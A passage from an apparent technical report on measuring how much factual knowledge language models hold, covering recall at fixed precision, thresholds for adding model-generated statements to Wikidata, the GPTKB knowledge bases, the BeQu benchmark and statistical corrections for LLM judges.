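Such a block of tied answers can reduce R@P90 to zero. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 48 of them are wrong. Precision in the block is 88%, no threshold can split the block, and the answers ranked below it are presumably worse. A user with a 90% target then keeps no answers, while a user with an 85% target keeps at least 400. If a second score ranked 300 of the 400 first, and only 12 of those were wrong, the user with the 90% target could keep at least those 300.

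Phillips and colleagues used a trained probe as the second score. The probe uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether its answer will be correct, and a simple regression combines this prediction with entropy. On biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could get Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer, so its recall at 90% precision would also have been close to zero. Adding the probe let the model reach a lower error rate.

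Neither kind of score was always better. On the quiz, the probe ranked Qwen's answers better than semantic entropy did (0.888 against 0.844 for the area under the ROC curve), but semantic entropy was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813). Combining the two kinds of score usually improved on entropy alone, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the harder medical dataset. A near-zero R@P90 from one score is therefore weak evidence that a small model has no reliable answers. Larger models may behave differently. A probe also needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

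### Questions with several correct answers

Agreement can also be low because a model knows several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* gives the example of a model that names a headache drug 20 times and is right 18 times. If acetaminophen is the only correct answer, its agreement is 0.9. If any over-the-counter headache drug is correct and the model says acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, agreement for acetaminophen is only 0.3.

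To measure how the number of correct answers affects confidence scores, the researchers wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Many ask for one person who won an award or held an office between two dates, so a wider range of dates allows more answers. They tested 15 confidence scores, drawing 20 answers per question for those based on repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while its agreement score fell from 0.513 to 0.359, a drop of 0.154 compared with 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers attribute the larger model's bigger drop to its greater knowledge, which gives it more correct answers to alternate between.

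The first token has the same weakness, because different answers usually start with different tokens. The entropy of the 70B model's first token rose from 1.22 to 1.68 as the number of correct answers went from one to six.

When answers are ranked by agreement, correct answers to questions with many right answers can fall below wrong answers to questions with only one. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of question, the area under the ROC curve for agreement dropped from 80.2% to 75.3%. They didn't measure recall at fixed precision, but a comparison of model sizes that used agreement could understate the larger model's R@P90. Ranking each relation separately, as the GPT study did, avoids comparing birthplaces with spoken languages, but questions about people who speak four languages are still ranked with questions about people who speak one.

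A true-or-false check is less sensitive to the number of correct answers, since a model can verify one name without choosing among several. With a list of candidates in the prompt, one version of this check gave almost the same average confidence for one correct answer as for six (88.1% and 87.9%). But the check ranked the mixed questions much worse than agreement did. The researchers' own method, which adds up the probabilities of all 20 sampled answers, reached 76.7%, a small gain over agreement. It needs token probabilities, and its score applies to the whole question, so it can't show which items in a list are wrong.

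Singhania and colleagues split the task of finding all the correct objects into two steps, ranking candidates and then selecting from them. For seven relations, such as a country's neighbours or a musician's instruments, they took BERT-large's 500 most probable words for the blank and removed words of the wrong type. They then compared rules for choosing among the rest, tuning the settings for each relation.

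One rule is to accept every object whose probability is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on the relation because BERT's probabilities for a blank add up to 1. If a country has eight neighbours, their probabilities can't average more than 0.125, while the sole neighbour of another country could get nearly 1. So even within a relation, a single threshold favours subjects with few correct objects.

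According to the paper's abstract, this threshold rule has the best F1, 49.5%. In the results table, however, 49.5% is the F1 of a simpler rule that takes the top *k* objects for every subject, and the threshold rule's F1 is 47.4%. The threshold rule scores lower only because of occupations, where it accepted so many objects that precision was 3.2%. Averaged over the other six relations, its F1 is 54.2%, against 53.2% for the top-*k* rule.

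The threshold is better than the top-*k* rule for users who need high precision. On the neighbours of states and provinces, many of them obscure, the threshold had 63.1% precision and the top-*k* rule 24.4%, at about the same recall, probably because a threshold can reject every candidate while the top-*k* rule must always answer. However, Singhania and colleagues compared the rules by F1. The threshold's precision exceeded 90% only for the official languages of countries (94.0%, with 75.8% recall), and those countries were well known, unlike many of the subjects in WD-Known.

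### Correct answers that don't match the reference

A model can also lose recall because of how it words an answer. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-70B what the Washington Square Arch is made of. It answered "marble", which did not match the reference answer, "Tuckahoe marble". Looser matching causes other errors. For example, the wrong answer "Paris" is closer in spelling to the reference "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" than the correct answer "RATP Group" is.

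One solution is to restrict the model to names from a fixed list. At each step, the program blocks every token that doesn't continue a name on the list, so a correct answer has only one possible spelling. On 19,137 questions, this raised the 70B model's F1 from 32.3% to 46.0%.

Most of that gain came from narrower lists, not better matching. The list for each question held only objects of the relevant relation, which ruled out many wrong answers. When El Hamdani and colleagues used one list of 3.6 million entities for all questions, F1 was 35.8%, and only 3.5 of the 13.7 points remained. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 8.3 of 12.2 points remained. Some of these smaller gains may also come from changed answers rather than changed spellings.

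Like the true facts missing from Freebase, these mismatches do the most harm near the top of the ranking. A model may give "marble" very high confidence as the arch's material, and the answer is then counted as an error near the top. A better confidence score ranks such answers higher, so strict matching can make a good score look bad.

El Hamdani and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their method of restricting answers to a list of names would change it. Once only one name on the list fits what the model has written so far, every remaining token is forced. If the program rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to add up to 1, each forced token gets a probability of 1, however low its original probability was. The probability of a whole name with a unique first token would then be just the probability of that first token.

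## From a measured threshold to 27 million unchecked Wikidata statements

Every R@P90 figure given so far for BERT and GPT-3 comes from questions whose answers Wikidata already had. To find facts that Wikidata lacked, Veseli and colleagues applied the thresholds in both 2023 studies to subjects with nothing recorded for a relation. The headline result for GPT-3 (the davinci model) was that thresholding could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at 90% precision. The 90% is a fair average of what human raters found, but most of the statements give the language of an article or a person. For owners, capitals and countries of origin, most of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong.

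### The procedure

Both studies followed the same four steps:

1. For each relation, find the confidence threshold that meets a precision target on known facts.
2. Collect subjects that have no object for that relation, and ask the model the same question about them.
3. Keep the answers that score above the threshold.
4. Have people judge a sample of the kept answers, and take the share they accept as the precision of all of them.

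The last step supplied what Knowledge Vault's local closed world assumption could not, a measurement of accuracy on empty entries.

A database doesn't list the facts it lacks, so step 2 needs a rule for choosing questions. Pairing subjects and relations at random would produce questions such as "What is the capital of Albert Einstein?" In the BERT study, Veseli and colleagues found the most common type of subject for each relation and sampled 10,000 subjects of that type whose entry for the relation was empty. For GPT-3 they picked the types by hand, such as software for "developer". Both rules make it likely that a question is sensible, but not that it has an answer.

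The studies also set their thresholds differently. The BERT thresholds were the scores at which precision on known facts reached 90%. For GPT-3, Veseli and colleagues took each relation's threshold from "the automated 75%-95% precision range" but didn't give the target for each relation. Some targets were almost certainly below 90%, because on known facts a 90% precision threshold kept only 1% of GPT-3's answers about countries of origin, yet 49% of the empty entries for that relation received an accepted answer. The 90% in the headline is therefore a result of the human check, not a standard that every threshold had to meet.

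### The check of BERT's answers

For each of seven relations, the researchers sampled 50 accepted answers (350 in all) from the version of BERT that had done best in their tuning experiments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked up each answer and rated it true, plausible, unknown, implausible or false. They had to support each rating with a link and a passage of text. The researchers counted "plausible" answers as true when calculating accuracy.

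| Relation | R@P90 on known facts | Empty entries with an accepted answer | True or plausible | True with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 0.23 | 28% | 90% | 52% |
| Native language | 0.79 | 86% | 82% | 48% |
| Spoken language | 0.51 | 77% | 82% | 46% |
| Headquarters | 0.04 | 8% | 82% | 34% |
| Original language of film | 0.29 | 37% | 76% | 56% |
| Developer | 0.11 | 2% | 62% | 50% |
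| Manufacturer | 0.15 | 0.8% | 22% | 20% |

All seven thresholds were chosen to give 90% precision, but only citizenship reached it. The shortfall for native language could be chance, because 41 correct answers out of 50 are just compatible with a true precision of 90%. But two other relations had the same result, and the combined 123 out of 150 gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 87%. Precision on the empty entries was therefore probably below the target even for BERT's better relations. Chance can't explain the shortfalls for developers and manufacturers.

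The figures also depend on counting "plausible" answers as correct. In one of the study's examples, BERT gave English as the native language of Marcus Adams, a Canadian football player whose Wikipedia page doesn't mention his native language. If only answers with supporting evidence count, no relation gets above 56%. That standard is too harsh as a measure of truth, since missing evidence doesn't make an answer wrong. Of the 26 native-language answers for which raters found evidence either way, 24 (92%) were true.

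The remaining answers are harder to trust. A rater who finds no evidence about a person with an Italian name will probably find "Italian" plausible because of the name, which may also be why BERT gave that answer. If the name is misleading, the rater and the model will make the same mistake. The researchers rated all 350 answers themselves and agreed with the workers on 69% of them using the full scale, and on 94% after reducing the scale to true and false. This agreement makes careless rating unlikely, but raters would also agree if they all judged by the name.

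### The check of GPT-3's answers

The GPT-3 check covered 800 accepted answers for 16 relations, apparently 50 for each. Raters could search the web and used a similar five-point scale, from "correct" and "likely" down to "false". The researchers counted both "correct" and "likely" answers as true, but did not report how many were rated only "likely".

| Relation | R@P90 on known facts | Empty entries with an accepted answer | Accepted statements | Correct or likely |
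|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of written work | 0.76 | 73% | 18,242,817 | 92% |
| Spoken language | 0.47 | 57% | 4,066,689 | 92% |
| Native language | 0.70 | 49% | 3,856,831 | 82% |
| Continent | 0.01 | 62% | 551,263 | 88% |
| Citizenship | 0.24 | 5% | 230,830 | 82% |
| Named after | 0.07 | 22% | 105,125 | 64% |
| Country of origin | 0.01 | 49% | 66,246 | 30% |
| Owned by | 0.39 | 6% | 24,986 | 24% |
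| Place of formation | 0.08 | 9% | 20,302 | 92% |
| Jurisdiction | 0.08 | 76% | 18,974 | 88% |
| Host country | 0.34 | 53% | 18,663 | 88% |
| Original language of film | 0.33 | 24% | 16,961 | 82% |
| Official language | 0.24 | 42% | 2,846 | 100% |
| Developer | 0.11 | 6% | 1,761 | 94% |
| Capital | 0.31 | 11% | 107 | 14% |
| Shares a border with | not given | 14% | 31 | 72% |
| **All 16** | | **58%** | **27,224,432** | **90%** |

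(The study gives 66% as the overall share of empty entries with an accepted answer, but its own counts, 27.2 million out of 46.9 million, give 58%.)

### What the 27 million statements are

The shares and averages here were calculated for this report from the study's table. The relation "language of written work" accounts for 67% of the accepted statements, and the three relations for written, spoken and native languages together account for 96%. The other 13 relations contribute about 1.06 million statements, of which about 79% are correct. Average accuracy is 90% when each relation is weighted by its number of statements, as the study reports, and 74% when all 16 relations are weighted equally.

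Leaving out the five relations with an accuracy below 75% would remove less than 1% of the statements and raise the overall precision of 90% by only 0.3 percentage points. An editor could do that, which is a good reason to check each relation separately. But the small difference also means that overall precision would be much the same whether or not the thresholds worked for owners and capitals.

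The threshold was hardly needed for the largest relation, the language of a work, because 91% of GPT-3's answers on known facts were correct without it. In one of the study's examples, GPT-3 correctly gave English as the language of an article called "Architecture and secondary structure of an entire HIV-1 RNA genome". The answer is easy to guess because the title is in English. Language-detection software could do the same for much less money, although both methods would fail on an article with a translated title. Wikidata lacks the language of about 25 million works, so GPT-3's statements could still be useful, but they are weak evidence that it has stored facts about obscure subjects.

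The estimate for this relation also rests on very few answers. If raters accept 46 out of 50, the 95% interval for the true precision runs from about 81% to 97%. Across 18.2 million statements, that is between 0.6 million and 3.4 million errors. If the other relations are as accurate as measured, overall precision would be between 83% and 93%.

The two studies also use "addable" differently. The BERT study multiplies the number of accepted answers by their accuracy, so its totals count only facts expected to be correct. The GPT study counts every accepted answer, and about 24.5 million of its 27.2 million would be correct. On the five relations both studies checked (native language, spoken language, citizenship, film language and developer), the expected number of correct facts is about 11.2 million for BERT and 7.1 million for GPT-3. GPT-3 did better on developers (1,655 correct facts against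 363), but BERT produced far more native languages and citizenships. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ and the samples are small, but GPT-3's larger total comes from language of written work, which the human check of BERT did not include.

### Why the thresholds did not transfer

"Owned by" was one of GPT-3's best relations on known facts, with 37% of its answers kept at 95% precision. On empty entries, only 6% of its answers passed the threshold, and raters judged just 24% of those correct. GPT-3 therefore gave a correct owner that passed the threshold for about 35 of every 100 subjects with a known owner, but for only one or two of every 100 with an empty entry. For capitals, it could keep 19% of its answers at 95% precision on known facts, but only 14% of the new answers that passed the threshold were correct. Every precision target was at least 75%, so loose targets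 can't explain these results.

One likely cause is that subjects with empty entries are more obscure. Weikum and colleagues describe how Wikidata acquires entities that have no Wikipedia article, such as an author or a public school added with little more than its identifiers in other databases. In the BERT check, for every relation except developer, fewer than a third of the subjects had an English Wikipedia article. WD-Known, the sample used to set the thresholds, also includes obscure subjects, but someone had recorded the fact in question for each of them.

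The manufacturer relation is an example of how this lowers precision. For every 1,000 known subjects, BERT's threshold accepted roughly 150 answers, about 135 right and 15 wrong. For every 1,000 subjects with an empty entry, it accepted 8, about 2 right and 6 wrong. Accepted wrong answers fell, but accepted right answers fell much further, probably because BERT had read nothing about most of these products. Obscurity matters less when a subject's name suggests the answer, as with citizenship and the language relations, where BERT's accepted share was higher on empty entries than on known facts.

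The other likely cause, which also affected Knowledge Vault, is that some empty entries have no true answer. A district may have no capital, and most things are not named after anybody, but every question in WD-Known has at least one answer.

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 of a model's answers to 1,000 labelled questions, and 450 of the 500 are correct. The model then answers 1,000 new questions, of which 400 have no true answer. On the other 600 it does as well as before, so the threshold accepts 300 answers and 270 are correct. If the threshold also accepts 20% of its answers to the unanswerable questions, that adds 80 errors. Precision falls from 90% to 270/380, or 71%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

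| New questions with no true answer | Accepted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 470 | 405 | 86% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 380 | 270 | 71% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 290 | 135 | 47% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 230 | 45 | 20% |

In general, let *u* be the share of questions with no true answer, *a* the share of answers accepted on answerable questions, *b* the share accepted on unanswerable ones, and *P* the precision on labelled questions. The new precision is

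$$P' = \frac{(1-u)\,a\,P}{(1-u)\,a + u\,b}.$$

If *b* is zero, precision stays at *P* no matter how many questions have no answer. A confidence score that is reliably low when a question has no answer would therefore solve the problem, but labels from filled entries alone can't show whether a score has this property.

This could account for much of the failure on capitals, owners and "named after". It explains the failure on country of origin less well, because nearly every product or film has one. The study doesn't report how many of the sampled questions had no answer, so we can't separate this effect from that of obscurity.

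The change from automatic scoring to human raters probably raised the accuracy figures for several relations, so the loss of precision on new subjects may be larger than it appears. Raters can accept "North America" where Wikidata has "Americas", and they can call an answer likely when they find no source. For jurisdiction, only 52% of GPT-3's answers on known facts matched Wikidata with no threshold, but raters accepted 88% of the new answers, even though 76% of the empty entries had received one.

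A better calibration set would include empty entries in their true proportions, with "no answer" as a possible label. The human checks only partly meet this need because they cover answers above the existing thresholds. Researchers could therefore use them to raise a threshold but not to lower one, and 50 answers per relation are too few to choose a new cutoff precisely. Formal guarantees would still require such a set, because they normally hold only if the labelled questions resemble the new ones.

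### Cost, and use as suggestions

The strongest argument for the GPT-3 result is its low price. Veseli and colleagues estimate that one query costs about 0.35 cents, so querying all of the roughly 48 million empty entries would have cost $168,000. They give the cost as about 0.7 cents for each statement kept, though $168,000 divided by 27.2 million is closer to 0.6 cents (0.7 is about right for each *correct* statement). They compare this with estimates from Paulheim (2018), whose *How much is a triple?* puts the cost per statement at one cent for automatic extraction and $2 for manual work. Even if half the statements were useless, GPT-3 would cost little more per useful statement than automatic extraction.

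That price doesn't include checking. The BERT study proposes offering the model's answers to human editors as suggestions, and estimates that a person could check one in about two minutes, at a cost of 40 cents. Dividing 40 cents by the accuracy gives the cost of each correct statement: 43 cents at 92% accuracy, $1.67 for owners at 24%, and $2.86 for capitals at 14%. Only the cost for capitals is higher than that of writing the statement by hand. Suggestions therefore save money on almost every relation, including some on which the thresholds clearly failed. But checking all 27 million statements would cost about $10.9 million and take about 900,000 hours, so volunteers would have to choose the relations they care about.

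Wikidata's editors already have tools for this work. *Wikidata* (2018), an article on how people and bots edit the database together, reports that fewer than 5% of human editors use semi-automated tools, but that the tools account for around 60% of human edits. Some let a user upload a list of statements, and others present suggestions for checking. Editors have also been cautious about bulk imports. When a team set out to move Freebase's contents into Wikidata, the community decided the data was not good enough to import directly, and the team built a tool that let editors review it first.

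### Missing references and ambiguous names

GPT-3 gives no reference even when its answer is correct, and Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy requires one from whoever adds a statement. The policy allows exceptions, and Wikidata contains many statements without references. But the policy describes Wikidata as a collection of what sources report, not of facts about the world, and a model's output doesn't fit that purpose. In the BERT check, raters found supporting evidence for 48% of the accepted native-language answers. At that rate, editors could expect to find references for about 3.2 million of the 6.8 million answers that BERT's threshold would accept.

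Software can help look for references. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) tests a language model that judges whether a document supports a statement, and reports an average precision of 88% on 3,438 biomedical statements. It concludes that the remaining errors still call for human oversight. A person would then check the reference instead of the fact, which is probably faster but not automatic.

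GPT-3 also answers with a name, while Wikidata needs an entity's identifier. This is a small problem for languages, because there are few of them and their names are mostly distinct. Veseli and colleagues consider a step that matches names to entities essential for relations with more than a few hundred possible objects, such as developers and owners, but their study didn't include one. More recently, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built this matching into the generation of facts. The subject can be ambiguous too. The standard prompt gave GPT-3 only the subject's name, so it couldn't distinguish two people called Marcus Adams.

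### Who the errors fall on

The average accuracy also hides the demographic bias that Veseli and colleagues expect when a model guesses a person's native language from their name. Suppose a model is right about 95% of people whose names are typical of their native language, but only 10% of everyone else. If 90% of people have typical names, the model's overall accuracy is still 86.5%.

A confidence threshold may make the result less representative in another way. If confidence is highest for names strongly associated with one language, people with those names will receive entries while people with names common in several countries will not.

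GPT-3's 3.86 million statements about native languages would also outnumber the 264,778 already in Wikidata by more than 14 to one. Someone who later used Wikidata to study how many French actors grew up speaking Arabic, for example, would mostly be counting actors with Arabic-sounding names.

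## GPTKB: estimating precision when no reference answers exist

Veseli and colleagues chose every question they put to BERT and GPT-3, including those Wikidata couldn't answer. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB without a preset list of questions, to find knowledge that benchmark designers wouldn't think to test. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for all the facts it could give about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for the same about each person, place or organisation named in the reply, and so on. The resulting knowledge base contains 101 million triples, with no answer key to score them against.

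### From one entity to 100 million triples

GPTKB prompts a language model for all facts about a subject as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more triples for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, with instructions to return an empty list if the subject is unknown. The model then separates the named entities among the objects from dates, numbers and phrases, and each new entity becomes a subject in the next layer of the crawl. Hu and colleagues stopped after ten layers and merged duplicate relation names such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

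Two later versions used larger models, GPT-4.1 for version 1.5 and GPT-5.1 for version 2.0. Version 2.0 also gives each entity an identifier and a short description, to distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*, for example. For each version, a language model judged about 1,000 triples against web search results.

| Version | Triples | Entities | Cost | True | Plausible | Implausible or false |
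|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2024) | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| 1.5 (2025) | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also checked 100 triples by hand for *GPTKB v1.5*. They found 75% true and 14% false, and couldn't decide on the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 66% to 82%, so the whole collection clearly falls short of 90% precision.

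The rise from 31% to 92.8% is not all due to better models. "Plausible" triples fit the search results without direct support, and counting them as true would raise the original version's share to 92%. The check also changed for version 2.0, with the judge writing its own search queries and being given GPTKB's description of the subject. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that hiding the description lowered the share of triples judged true from 92.8% to 80%. That may be because the judge needed the description to distinguish people with the same name. But GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, which Hu and colleagues warn could bias the judge.

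Human judges also disagreed. One researcher judged 94.5% of 200 triples from version 2.0 to be true. A second checked 100 of these, judged 90% true, and agreed with the first on 90 of them. Whether the estimated precision falls just short of a 95% target or well below it could therefore depend on who checks the triples.

### Why GPTKB has no R@P90

GPTKB lacks the list of questions, the count of facts sought and the confidence score for each answer that are needed to compute R@P90.

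The model chooses the relations as well as the answers, so nobody notices when it leaves out a fact. The prompt also affects how many triples it writes. In the original version of GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and the prompt suggests both 10 and 50 as triple counts.

Recall can't be measured directly because nobody has a list of every true fact about millions of entities. Wikidata can't supply one, since it lacks about 37% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0. But judging models by precision alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. In a trial on 100 entities, 86.5% of GPT-5 nano's triples were true, compared with 83.5% of GPT-5.1's. Hu and colleagues still chose GPT-5.1, because it gave a median of 47 triples per entity and GPT-5 nano gave only 8.

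The published triples also have no confidence score. Version 2.0 stores only the labels and identifiers of each triple's subject, relation and object. Version 1.5 also stores the layer at which the crawl reached an entity and the entity that led to it. The 2024 paper mentions filtering by the model's stated confidence only as a possible next step.

The layer can't serve as a confidence score. Quality fell with depth in the original version, but in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found no significant decline with depth in the accuracy of version 1.5's triples. Selecting by topic doesn't help much either, because the share of true triples ranged only from 67.5% (sports) to 75.7% (locations) across the seven topics they compared.

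Version 1.5 contains about 75 million true triples. By the bound used earlier, a perfect ranking could keep up to 84% of the collection at 90% precision (0.755/0.9), or about 84 million triples. Without scores to rank the triples, a user can't select this subset.

### Whether repeated runs supply a score

Agreement among repeated answers can serve as a confidence score, and one study of GPTKB's method came close to producing such a score. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran the crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini on each of three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They kept the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs.

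One could rank triples by how many runs contain them. But Giordano and Razniewski deliberately didn't test whether the triples were true, so nobody knows what precision a count of 3 or 8 implies. They set the cutoff at three runs based on the shape of the curve showing how many triples survive each cutoff, not on a precision target.

The count may also be a poor guide to truth. It requires identical wording, so a paraphrase counts as disagreement. A triple can also be missing from a run because the crawl never reached its subject. The first run produced seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a figure from Babylonian myth. The fifth run matched them, and the other eight had nothing on the subject. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that were in the first run but not the second, and the main reason for their absence was that the second run lacked the entities leading to them. A better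 test would query every subject in every run, match answers by meaning and check the truth of a sample of triples at each count.

### Recall against a collection of texts

BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, was released in May 2026 and makes recall measurable by fixing the subjects and collecting texts about them. It has 10,000 entities drawn at random from Wikipedia, each with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. The researchers collected each entity's article and up to 20 web documents, and a language model extracted about 110 reference triples per entity from the article and the web search snippets.

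The model under test receives GPTKB's prompt. Another language model, Gemma 4 26B, then acts as judge in two directions:

- For precision, the judge reads one of the tested model's triples and the ten most relevant passages from the texts. The triple counts as correct only if the passages support it, so an undecided case lowers precision as much as a contradiction.
- For recall, the judge reads one reference triple and everything the tested model wrote about the entity, and decides whether the reference fact follows from it.

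The researchers tested 20 models in September and October 2026, using 500 of the entities, five runs per model and 1,000 judged triples in each direction per run. The results for seven of the models show the range:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |
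| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% |

No model exceeded 35% recall. These figures cover everything each model wrote, with no ranking by confidence. GPT-5 Nano's whole output meets the 90% precision target, so its recall at 90% precision is 8.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same measure could be anywhere from 0 to 34.9%, depending on how well a confidence score separated its right triples from its wrong ones.

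Changing the prompt is a poor substitute for a threshold. With reasoning off, asking GPT-5.4 for far fewer facts raised its precision from 71.5% to 77.7% but cut recall from 27.4% to 20.7%. Restricting it to a fixed list of relations gave 83.9% precision but only 11.7% recall.

The recall figures depend on how many documents the researchers collected. In a check on 100 entities, 20 web documents contained on average 41% of the information found in 200 documents. If a model's triples covered none of the additional facts, a recall of 34.9% would fall to about 14%. Low recall also doesn't prove that a model lacks the missing facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect is deliberate abstention, possibly a result of safety training.

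The precision figures also leave out errors about entities that don't exist, because every entity in the main test is real. Given 100 invented entities, GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91. Similarly, the thresholds for Wikidata came only from questions that had an answer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The researchers tested the judge on 7,479 triples taken from the Wikipedia articles, and it accepted 91.5% of them. They attribute most of the failures to searches that missed the relevant passage and to poor triples from the web. The judge also accepted 2.2% of 3,065 false triples, which were made by replacing a triple's object with one from another entity's triple. On a small sample, its labels matched human labels 80% of the time (84% for precision and 75% for recall).

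Real errors are probably harder to catch than swapped objects. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from GPTKB that they couldn't verify. In 32 the object was wrong, usually because the model had named something related, such as the wrong Ohio congressional district for William McKinley. Suppose, then, that a judge passes 91.5% of true triples and 10% of false ones. If 950 of 1,000 triples are true, it passes about 869 true ones and 5 false ones, which gives an estimated precision of about 87% when the actual precision is 95%.

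Even a set with no errors would have a measured precision of only 91.5% with this judge. A user who set a 95% precision target using the judge's labels would normally keep no answers, and a measured precision of 90% would require a true precision of about 98%.

If *s* is the share of true triples the judge passes, *f* the share of false ones it passes, and $\theta$ the true precision, the measured precision is $m = \theta s + (1-\theta)f$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

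$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this 1978 correction, with both pass rates estimated from a labelled calibration set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form and notes that it requires *s* > *f*.

The result depends heavily on those estimates. The table keeps the measured precision at 87.4% and changes only the assumed pass rates.

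| True triples passed | False triples passed | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10% | 98.0% |
| 91.5% | 10% | 95.0% |
| 94% | 10% | 92.2% |
| 91.5% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| 91.5% | 30% | 93.4% |

When precision is near 95%, almost all the triples are true, so the pass rate for true triples, *s*, matters most. An error of one percentage point in *s* moves the corrected precision by about 1.2 points in the opposite direction, while the same error in the pass rate for false triples moves it by only 0.06 points. A few points matter a lot because 92.2% precision means almost four times as many errors as 98.0%. With only 100 labelled true triples, the estimate of *s* would be uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, and the corrected precision by more than six.

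*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If *s* is 60% and *f* is 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, so it multiplies any error in the measured precision by five. BeQu's judge is much better than that, and the sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the 91.5%.

But the judge's pass rate on Wikipedia triples may not apply to triples that a model writes. GPT-5 Nano's measured precision of 92.8% is above 91.5%, so the formula puts its true precision at more than 101%. The model wrote only about four triples per entity, and these may have been simple facts that the judge could easily confirm. For GPT-5.4, the formula raises precision from 84.4% to 91% or 92%, enough to meet a 90% target. That result isn't reliable, because the same pass rate gives an impossible figure for another model.

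A different correction, PPI++, starts from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the difference between the labelled sample and the full set. Suppose people find 94% of 200 accepted triples true, while the judge passes 88% of those 200 and 87% of all the accepted triples. The simplest form of PPI++ subtracts the judge's 1-point difference from 94%, which gives an estimate of 93%. The full version scales this adjustment to reduce variance. PPI++ doesn't require separate estimates of how often the judge passes true and false triples, but it does need human labels for the output under study.

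### Recording beliefs and selecting facts

The lack of a confidence score in GPTKB fits its developers' main aim, which is to record what a model believes. In 2024, Hu and colleagues considered "belief base" as good a name as "knowledge base", and they describe version 2.0 as an approximation of a model's factual beliefs, not a gold standard. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool for building such collections from any model, with false beliefs included on purpose. One example is a model's statement that the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco has two wings near its base, when they are near the top.

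Filtering out such errors would defeat that purpose, because a researcher studying a model's beliefs wants to know whether it repeats a statement across runs and prompts, whether or not the statement is true. Someone adding facts to a database needs to exclude false statements, however consistently the model repeats them.

GPTKB's triples could still supply candidates for such a database. A user would first have to give each triple a confidence score, for example by asking the model about it several times. People would then check a random sample across the range of scores, and the user could use their labels to choose a threshold. Recall would remain unknown, but the user could report how many triples the threshold keeps and estimate what share of the collection's true triples it keeps.

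## COIN and related methods: thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold chosen from a labelled sample usually has higher precision on that sample than on new answers. Suppose the true precision at some threshold is 94%. In a sample of 200 accepted answers, the measured precision will be 95% or higher about a third of the time by chance. R@P95 makes such errors more likely because it is computed by checking every cutoff and choosing the loosest one that reaches 95%, which tends to be one where the sample happens to contain too few errors. Veseli and colleagues measured precision on the same answers they used to place the cutoff, so their R@P90 and R@P95 figures for BERT and GPT-3 are probably slightly optimistic.

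### How many labelled answers a target needs

Suppose 8 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, an observed precision of 96%. If the true error rate were 7.1%, a sample of 200 would contain eight or fewer errors 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 7%, so the sample supports a claim of 93% precision but not 95%.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *w* errors among *m* accepted answers, it is the error rate *R* at which a sample of *m* would contain *w* or fewer errors with probability 0.05. With no errors, the condition is $(1-R)^m = 0.05$. Since $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048 and $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051, it takes 59 correct answers in a row to support 95% precision. Each error raises the number needed:

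| Errors found | Accepted answers needed for 95% precision | Accepted answers needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 5 | 208 | 103 |
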